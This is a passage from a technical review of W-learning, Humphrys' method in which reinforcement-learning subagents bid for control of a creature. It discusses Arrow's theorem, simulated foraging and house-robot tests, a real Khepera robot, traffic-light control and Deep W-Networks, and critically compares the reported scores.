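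Someone still has to decide what counts as too many. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that methods designed for subagents with one common goal quietly assume that their preferences are comparable, and that this assumption fails when the goals conflict. Their argument uses a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow about voting. The subagents are the voters and the actions are the candidates. As Simpkins and Isbell set it out, a good rule for choosing the action would have five properties:

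- Universality: it works for any set of subagents.
- Unanimity: if every subagent prefers the same action, the creature takes it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one subagent's Q-values does not change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no subagent gets its way all the time.

With three or more actions, no rule has all five properties. Scale invariance is the property that rules out W-learning's way of choosing. In state x of the earlier example, dividing subagent 2's rewards by ten cuts its loss from 0.9 to 0.09, just below the 0.1 that subagent 1 stands to lose, so W-learning switches to action 1. A scale-invariant rule cannot compare those two losses. It can use only each subagent's preferences on that subagent's own scale, so combining them is much the same problem as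 combining votes in an election.

Humphrys discusses a rule, adapted from a system by John Grefenstette, that multiplies the subagents' Q-values together. The designer then doesn't have to set the scale of each subagent's values. Suppose two subagents rate turning right at 0.9 and 0.8, and turning left at 0.4 and 0.9. The products are 0.72 and 0.36, so the creature turns right, and it would still do so if one subagent's values were ten times larger. But the rule can fail with negative values. An action that four subagents all rate at −0.2 beats one that they all rate at 0.1, because the minus signs cancel. The designer can make every value positive by adding a constant, but the choice of constant can change the action. Adding 10 to the first subagent's values makes the products 8.72 and 9.36, so the creature turns left.

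The smallest-worst-loss rule also lacks independence, as a small example shows:

| Q-values | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subagent 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Subagent 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 6 |

The worst losses for actions 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 3.5 and 4, so the creature takes action 2. If something blocks action 3, subagent 2's best remaining value falls to 2.5 and its losses shrink. The worst losses are now 1.5 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, so the creature takes action 1, even though each subagent's values for those two actions are the same as before.

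Humphrys deliberately gave up scale invariance in W-learning, so his tuning is compatible with the theorem. Losing scale invariance is a small drawback when one designer or one evolutionary process tunes the creature as a whole. But tuning doesn't help a programmer who wants to combine subagents that other people wrote, which is the case that concerns Bhat and colleagues. Each new subagent would require another round of tuning, and the programmer would need some standard for judging the whole creature.

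Bhat and colleagues proposed making that standard explicit with a "benevolent dictator" that chooses between the subagents according to stated trade-offs. Simpkins and Isbell later gave such an arbitrator its own reward and let it learn which subagent to obey in each state, which is close to Lin's switch. Gupta and colleagues' arbitrator learns a weight for each subagent in each state, then takes the action with the highest weighted total. Humphrys had seen that a robot navigation system in which subagents voted needed weights of this kind, but its designer had no automatic way to set them. In Humphrys' own scheme, the global score sets only one number per subagent, so everything that varies from state to state must come from the losses.

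### A mind made of competitors

William James and Sigmund Freud had already described the mind as a struggle between parts. Humphrys wanted a version precise enough to run as a program, and W-learning is one, with the strength of a drive treated as an expected loss.

Because subagents bid for control, a minor goal can interrupt a major one. Suppose the feeding subagent outbids the cleaning subagent whenever the creature is hungry, but the cleaning subagent bids more when the creature is very dirty and has just eaten. The creature then cleans itself only when it is very dirty and has just eaten, and it needs no timer to stop it eating. A subagent's bid doesn't rise just because it has gone without control, however long that lasts, and Humphrys saw no pain in this, "only information". This differs from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's description of drives as pressure that builds up until it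 has to be released, even at a pointless moment.

The share of states in which a subagent leads is a poor measure of its power. A weak subagent may lead in many states only because its actions there suit a strong one, which would take over if they didn't.

The whole creature's goal is harder to identify. Humphrys raises the question near the end of the thesis and works it out only for the total rule, which maximises the sum of the Q-values at each step. A creature that wanted the greatest total over time would instead maximise the discounted sum of all the subagents' rewards, and would be a single Q-learner with one global reward. He gives no corresponding quantity for W-learning, and the example with the blocked action suggests that there isn't a simple one. If the creature gave each action a single fixed value, losing action 3 could not reverse its choice between the other two. A goal invented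 afterwards to fit its behaviour, such as doing whatever it does in each state, would not predict what it does when its options change.

W-learning also leaves out strategy. Humphrys found little use for game theory because a subagent's best course is nearly always to try to get control, which is true for subagents this simple. A cleverer one might accept a small loss now to bring the creature into a state where its rivals have little at stake, but a Q-learner cannot discover this plan because its values are calculated as if it will have control in every state. The subagents can't bargain either, because they have no way to offer control in one state in return for control in another. A subagent that reported ten times its true loss would win more often with no penalty. Only the fixed calculation that produces its bid prevents this.

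Humphrys compares his scheme with Eric Baum's 1996 model of the mind as a "Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots". Baum's agents are single rules that link a condition to an action, and in a typical run between 20 and 250 of them exist at once. The highest bidder acts, pays its bid to the previous winner, and collects the reward from the world and the next winner's payment. A rule that pays 5, earns 1 from the world and receives 4.5 from its successor makes a profit of 0.5. A rule that exaggerates its bids, so that it regularly pays more than it gets back, goes bankrupt and disappears.

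All of Baum's rules serve one goal, so their bids are estimates of reward, closer to Q-values than to W-values. Humphrys considered extending the market to subagents with different goals. He noted that because only the winner gets the reward, two subagents that proposed the same action would still bid against each other, and neither would gain from a compromise. He suggested letting every subagent benefit from a good action, as in W-learning, even if the result was less like an economy.

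Humphrys was more attracted to the idea of a mind as an ecosystem, which he took from the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Goals would arise, compete and die out inside one creature. Under Negotiated W-learning, the established subagents would bid more as soon as a newcomer threatened them, so some collections with low bids might still be hard to invade. He also imagined a careless subagent that runs the creature most of the time, surrounded by specialists that each notice particular dangers and outbid it only when disaster is close. He left all of these ideas for future work.

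## Tests in simulation, on a robot and in later systems

Humphrys first tested W-learning on the foraging creature, in a simulation he called Ant World. Ant World has few enough states that he could map which subagent won each one. He then moved on to the house robot, whose world is too large to map, and compared W-learning with other methods by their scores.

### Ant World

The creature lives on a grid whose opposite edges join, so it can always run from a predator without getting stuck in a corner. At each time step it moves one square in any of eight directions or stays still. It can carry one piece of food at a time and put it down only at the nest. It senses the directions of the nest, the nearest visible food and the nearest visible predator, and whether it is carrying food. Together these give 1,800 possible states. The food subagent senses only the food and whether the creature is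 carrying any.

In the best forager that Humphrys found, the food subagent gets 1.62 for picking up food, the nest subagent 0.15 for arriving at the nest, and the predator subagent 0.17 for escaping a predator. Their learned bids fall in these ranges:

| Subagent | Not carrying food | Carrying food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | 0.084 to 0.195 | −0.098 to −0.008 |
| Nest | 0 to 0.083 | 0 to 0.083 |
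| Predator | −0.008 to 0.037 | −0.008 to 0.037 |

With these bids, the food subagent nearly always wins control while the creature is looking for food, and the nest subagent usually wins it while the creature is carrying food.

The food subagent won 49.27% of all the states, the nest subagent 34.97% and the predator subagent 15.75%. The creature is carrying food in half of the states, so the food subagent's share amounts to nearly all of the other half.

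The food subagent's bids turn negative because it cannot sense the nest, and Humphrys gives two other possible causes of a negative W-value. The world may not be Markov, so that the subagent cannot learn the best actions for its own reward, or a rival's action may be nearly as good as the subagent's own and have had lucky results. Luck averages out with experience, but the other causes can keep a W-value negative permanently. A persistently negative W-value is therefore a sign that one subagent relies on another for something it cannot learn to do itself. Humphrys could have removed this reliance by letting the food subagent sense the nest, but it would then have had 180 states to learn about, compared with 20 and 9 for the two separate subagents.

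Humphrys did not expect how the nest and predator subagents divided the remaining states. His program reported a diagonal direction only when the nest lay exactly on that diagonal, and rounded every in-between angle to north, south, east or west. When the nest was on a diagonal, its subagent could reach it without changing direction and bid between 0.041 and 0.083. In the other four directions, the nest subagent never bid more than 0.012, and the predator subagent often won. Humphrys changed the rounding for the house robot.

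A different set of rewards produced the best predator-avoider. The rewards for food and the nest were almost the same as before, but the reward for escaping a predator was 1.23 instead of 0.17. The predator subagent's share of states rose to 49.01%, while the food subagent's fell to 35.22% and the nest subagent's to 15.78%.

Another reason the subagents cooperate so easily is that Humphrys rewarded events rather than conditions. The nest subagent is rewarded when the creature arrives, so it gains nothing by keeping the creature there. If it were rewarded for every step in the nest, it would bid to stay. Likewise, a food subagent rewarded for every step the creature held food would try to keep the creature still.

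### House Robot

The house robot moves around a building whose inner walls and entrances change from run to run. People cross the building at random and leave dirt, and the robot must get close to a person to tell whether they are family or a stranger. Fires start at random and spread, and the robot puts out a burning square by moving onto it. Smoke is the only thing it can sense through walls.

Five of the eight subagents match the robot's five tasks, which concern dirt, the plug, strangers, the family and fires. A sixth gets a reward for identifying a person. The last two are a centre-seeker, which gets a reward for losing sight of a wall, and a wall-follower, which gets a reward for keeping a wall in the same direction. No subagent has more than 30 states.

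Humphrys scored each method by the global reward, in points per 100 steps:

| Method | Points | Values to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 | 10,800,000 |
| Hand-written program | 8.612 | – |
| W-learning with subspaces | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 | 9,601,440 |
| W-learning with the full state | 14.871 | 9,601,440 |
| W=Q | 15.313 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |

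The last column gives the number of entries that lookup tables would need. For the three methods that would need millions of entries, Humphrys used neural networks instead.

Contests in negotiated W-learning also ended quickly. With eight subagents a contest can take up to nine rounds, but the average over about 40,000 time steps was 2.3. Two rounds were enough in 68% of contests and three in another 30%, and none took more than five.

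The hand-written program dealt with fire first, then people, then dirt, but W-learning with subspaces produced a different order. Its fire subagent never bid more than 0.078, while the dirt subagent bid up to 0.177 and won in most situations where the robot could see both dirt and smoke. The stranger-watcher made the highest bids, up to 0.499, when the robot had a known stranger nearby, because that subagent gets its reward at every step. If a wall blocked the way to a fire, the fire subagent bid even less because several ways around the wall were almost equally good, so other subagents could choose the direction.

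Some subagents hardly bid because others did their work. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys describes how the identifying subagent relied on the stranger-watcher, which also approaches unknown people in case they are strangers. In seven of the eight directions, the identifying subagent's bid for an unidentified person was between −0.112 and −0.193. In the remaining direction the roles were reversed, with the identifying subagent bidding 0.240 and the stranger-watcher −0.108. The plug subagent ended up with a reward of only 0.01 because the centre-seeker took the robot past the plug often enough. The wall-follower also had a reward of 0.01, but because it was useless.

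### Why W=Q beat plain W-learning

Humphrys suggests that W=Q's failure to make small diversions did little harm because the house robot has few chances to make them. Nearly all its goals are to move toward or away from something. If one subagent rates two actions almost equally, the actions are probably moves in similar directions, so the other subagents will rate them almost equally too. In the house robot, the 0 in his two-subagent example would be more like 0.8.

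Humphrys also blames the averaged bids that come from learning W-values in subspaces. Learning W-values for the full state raised the score from 13.446 to 14.871, although the bids were still averages over all rivals.

The result for Negotiated W-learning suggests that these averages mattered more than the lack of diversions. Like W=Q, this method stores 1,440 Q-values and computes its bids afresh in each situation, but it bids losses and scored 2.9 points more. That advantage would be hard to explain if losses carried little useful information in this world. Humphrys, though, called the choice between W=Q and bidding by loss "perhaps still an open question".

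### How fair the comparison was

In *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, Humphrys's search for good reward sizes started with 60 random sets and ran for 30 generations, so it could test up to 1,800 sets against the global score. He ran this search for W=Q and for each of the three forms of W-learning, and argued that it ensured equal effort for each method. The single Q-learner and hierarchical Q-learning had no reward sizes to tune in this way.

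The search also found that the robot could exploit the score by jumping in and out of the plug, when the global reward still gave a full point for each arrival. That robot averaged 29.590 points per 100 steps, and took breaks from this only because fires would otherwise have lost it too many points. Much information about the global reward therefore reached the subagents through their reward sizes.

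Humphrys gave hierarchical Q-learning only the five subagents that matched the robot's tasks, to keep the switch's learning problem small, and fixed all their rewards at 1. The fixed rewards did no harm, because the size of a reward doesn't change what a subagent proposes. Leaving out the other subagents may have lowered its score, however. The search gave the centre-seeker a substantial reward, between 0.41 and 0.80, in all four tuned methods, and hierarchical Q-learning had no centre-seeker. Its lead of 0.2 points over W-learning with subspaces is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

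The single Q-learner trained on 140,000 time steps, replayed many times, in a world with 1.2 million states, so it never visited most of them. Even a simple hand-written program beat it, so its behaviour was clearly far from the best possible. Its score is evidence that the full problem is hard to learn, which was one of Humphrys' reasons for using subagents, but not that having one global goal makes a creature do worse.

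Comparing the four tuned methods with each other is fairer, since they had the same subagents and the same kind of search. But Humphrys reports only the best score for each, not how much the scores varied between searches. A gap of half a point, such as the one between W=Q and W-learning with the full state, could be due to chance.

Humphrys never ran the smallest-worst-loss rule or the total rule, although both need only the 1,440 Q-values he already had. He expected the smallest-worst-loss rule to do even better than Negotiated W-learning.

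### A real robot

Surmeli and Gross (2002), in *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, compared W-learning with a single learner that had learned its task well, on a much smaller problem than the house robot's. This comparison wasn't possible in the house robot's world, which was too large for a single learner. Their robot, a miniature wheeled Khepera with infrared sensors and a camera that sees in all directions, drove around a maze with wooden obstacles and patches of coloured light on the floor.

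One subagent learned to drive fast and straight without hitting anything, another to drive onto blue patches, and a third to avoid red ones. They learned with Sarsa, and each had a program that sorted its sensor readings into 15 typical situations. The single learner received all the sensor readings together, sorted them into 50 situations, and learned from the sum of the three rewards. Surmeli and Gross started the robot from seven positions and let it drive until it crashed or had taken 51 steps. They added up the average reward per step from the seven positions:

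| Controller | Score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single learner | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Total rule | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Learned W-values | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Learned W-values, full state | −0.7 | 1.9 |
| Obstacle subagent alone | −3.9 | 4.8 |
| Random actions | −23.9 | 9.1 |

Every way of combining the subagents did better on average than any subagent alone, so W-learning coordinated them on a real robot. The differences among Negotiated W-learning, the total rule and learned W-values are much smaller than the standard deviations, so their order means little. The single learner led by 4.3, a larger difference, but one no greater than the standard deviation of its own results. Learning W-values for the full state gave the worst of the combined results, although it had improved the house robot's score.

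Surmeli and Gross attribute the single learner's success partly to its access to all the sensor readings. It could use any reading as a landmark for any goal, while each subagent had only its own readings. The single learner also learned from the total reward, so it could weight the three goals differently in different places. W-learning had one fixed set of weights, and they found that different weights worked better in different situations. The single learner could also account for the travel between goals, while each subagent's policy accounted only for its own goal. Sarsa could have corrected for this if the subagents had learned while sharing the robot, but W-learning started from subagents that were already fully trained.

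With 50 situations and nine actions, the single learner had only 450 values to learn, while the house robot's single learner would have needed 10.8 million. The two experiments suggest that dividing a creature into competing subagents improves performance when the whole problem is too large to learn, but reduces it somewhat when the problem is small enough.

### Traffic lights that bid for their neighbours

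In W-learning, the subagents compete to control a single body. Dusparic and Cahill (2009), in *Distributed W-Learning*, extended it to multiple agents that affect each other and tested it on traffic lights. Each set of lights is an agent with its own subagents, and its actions can block the next junction or send too many cars to it.

They gave each junction extra subagents that act on behalf of its neighbours. For every subagent at a neighbouring junction, the junction has a copy that observes the neighbour's state and gets a reward whenever the neighbour's subagent does. The copy learns which of the junction's actions help the neighbour, and also learns a W-value. Before the contest, the junction multiplies the copy's bid by a cooperation coefficient C between 0 and 1. At C = 0.2, for example, a neighbour's bid must be more than five times the best local bid to win. At C = 0, each junction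 runs ordinary W-learning on its own.

The simulation used a map of central Dublin with 62 sets of traffic lights and ran with about 35,000 or about 60,000 vehicles over 12 hours. Buses made up 5% of the traffic. Every junction had a subagent that got 100 points whenever congestion was lower than at the previous step. The 46 junctions on bus routes had another subagent that got 120 points when no bus was waiting.

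Dusparic and Cahill compared the system with lights that changed in a fixed cycle and with lights that adjusted each phase to the amount of traffic. With both subagents, cars waited on average 17% as long as they did under the adjusting lights in light traffic, and 22% as long in heavy traffic. For buses, the figures were 13% and 24%. The bus subagent did badly on its own because the cars it ignored filled the roads and held up the buses.

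Cooperation accounted for part of the improvement. It cut waiting times for cars to 38% of their level under ordinary W-learning at each junction in light traffic, and to 72% in heavy traffic. For buses, the figures were 32% and 74%. The best value of C was 0.2 in light traffic and 0.5 in heavy traffic. Full cooperation, C = 1, was worse than any value tested except 0. In light traffic, junctions often have little at stake, so a heavily reduced bid from a neighbour can still win.

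These are large gains over ordinary traffic lights, but much of them could come from reinforcement learning in general. The subagent for overall congestion, working alone, also cut the wait for cars to about 30% of the wait under the adjusting lights. The experiment did not include the total rule or W=Q, so it doesn't show that bidding by loss was the best way to combine the two goals. In earlier work without cooperation, Dusparic and Cahill found that W-learning did better than a single learner that used the combined states of both goals.

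### Neural networks for the bids

In *Deep W-Networks*, Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic (2022) replaced W-learning's tables with neural networks so that it could work with very large sets of states, such as images. Each subagent has one network for its Q-values and another for its W-value. At first the creature nearly always picks its leader at random, but it does so less often as learning goes on.

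Humphrys had worried that a network would forget a leader's bid without new losses to train on. Hribar and colleagues keep training each subagent's network on its stored past losses, which should slow the forgetting. But those losses occurred under different leaders, so the bids may again be averages over several rivals.

Their update formula also differs from Humphrys' in one term. In the notation used earlier, it takes each sample of the loss as

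Qᵢ(x,aₖ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y,b))

where aₖ is the action that the creature carried out. Humphrys' formula begins with Qᵢ(x,aᵢ), the value of the subagent's own proposal. The change may be only a misprint, but it matters. Once the Q-values are accurate, the formula compares an action's expected value with the result of that same action, and the difference averages zero whichever subagent leads. A program that followed it would end up with bids near zero, and errors in the Q-values would decide who won.

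Hribar and colleagues compared Deep W-Networks with a deep Q-network, a single Q-learner that uses a neural network and receives the sum of the rewards. In one test, a car had to build up momentum to climb out of a valley, with separate penalties for time, for accelerating forward and for accelerating backward. The two methods needed about the same number of steps. In the other test, a submarine looked for treasure, with a penalty for each step and larger treasures further away. Deep W-Networks did worse than the single learner when both methods learned from scratch. Hribar and colleagues claim that their system outperforms the single learner, but in the treasure test it did so only when the subagents first spent 2,500 of the 5,000 episodes learning separately. Humphrys had advised letting the Q-values settle before the contest begins.

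Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, then used Deep W-Networks to control a web server that can switch among 42 configurations while it runs. They kept the algorithm, including the altered formula. One subagent tried to reduce response time and the other the cost of the configuration. The costs were artificial: the experimenters generated them at random and added cases where a fast configuration was expensive. They compared the system with a deep Q-network and with a simple rule that almost always picks the configuration that has done best so far. Over the last hundred steps, the averages and standard deviations were:

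| Method | Response time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep W-Networks | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 |
| Simple rule | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 |

Deep W-Networks had the lowest response time, but the differences are far smaller than the spread, as Rosero and colleagues acknowledge. The spread is large because the server kept switching between configurations, while the simple rule settled on one. Rosero and colleagues regard the switching as flexibility, but it gave no advantage when response time and cost are added together. The sum was 0.404 for Deep W-Networks, 0.387 for the deep Q-network and 0.371 for the simple rule. The deep Q-network and the simple rule had learned to reduce this sum, with an extra penalty for values above 0.5.
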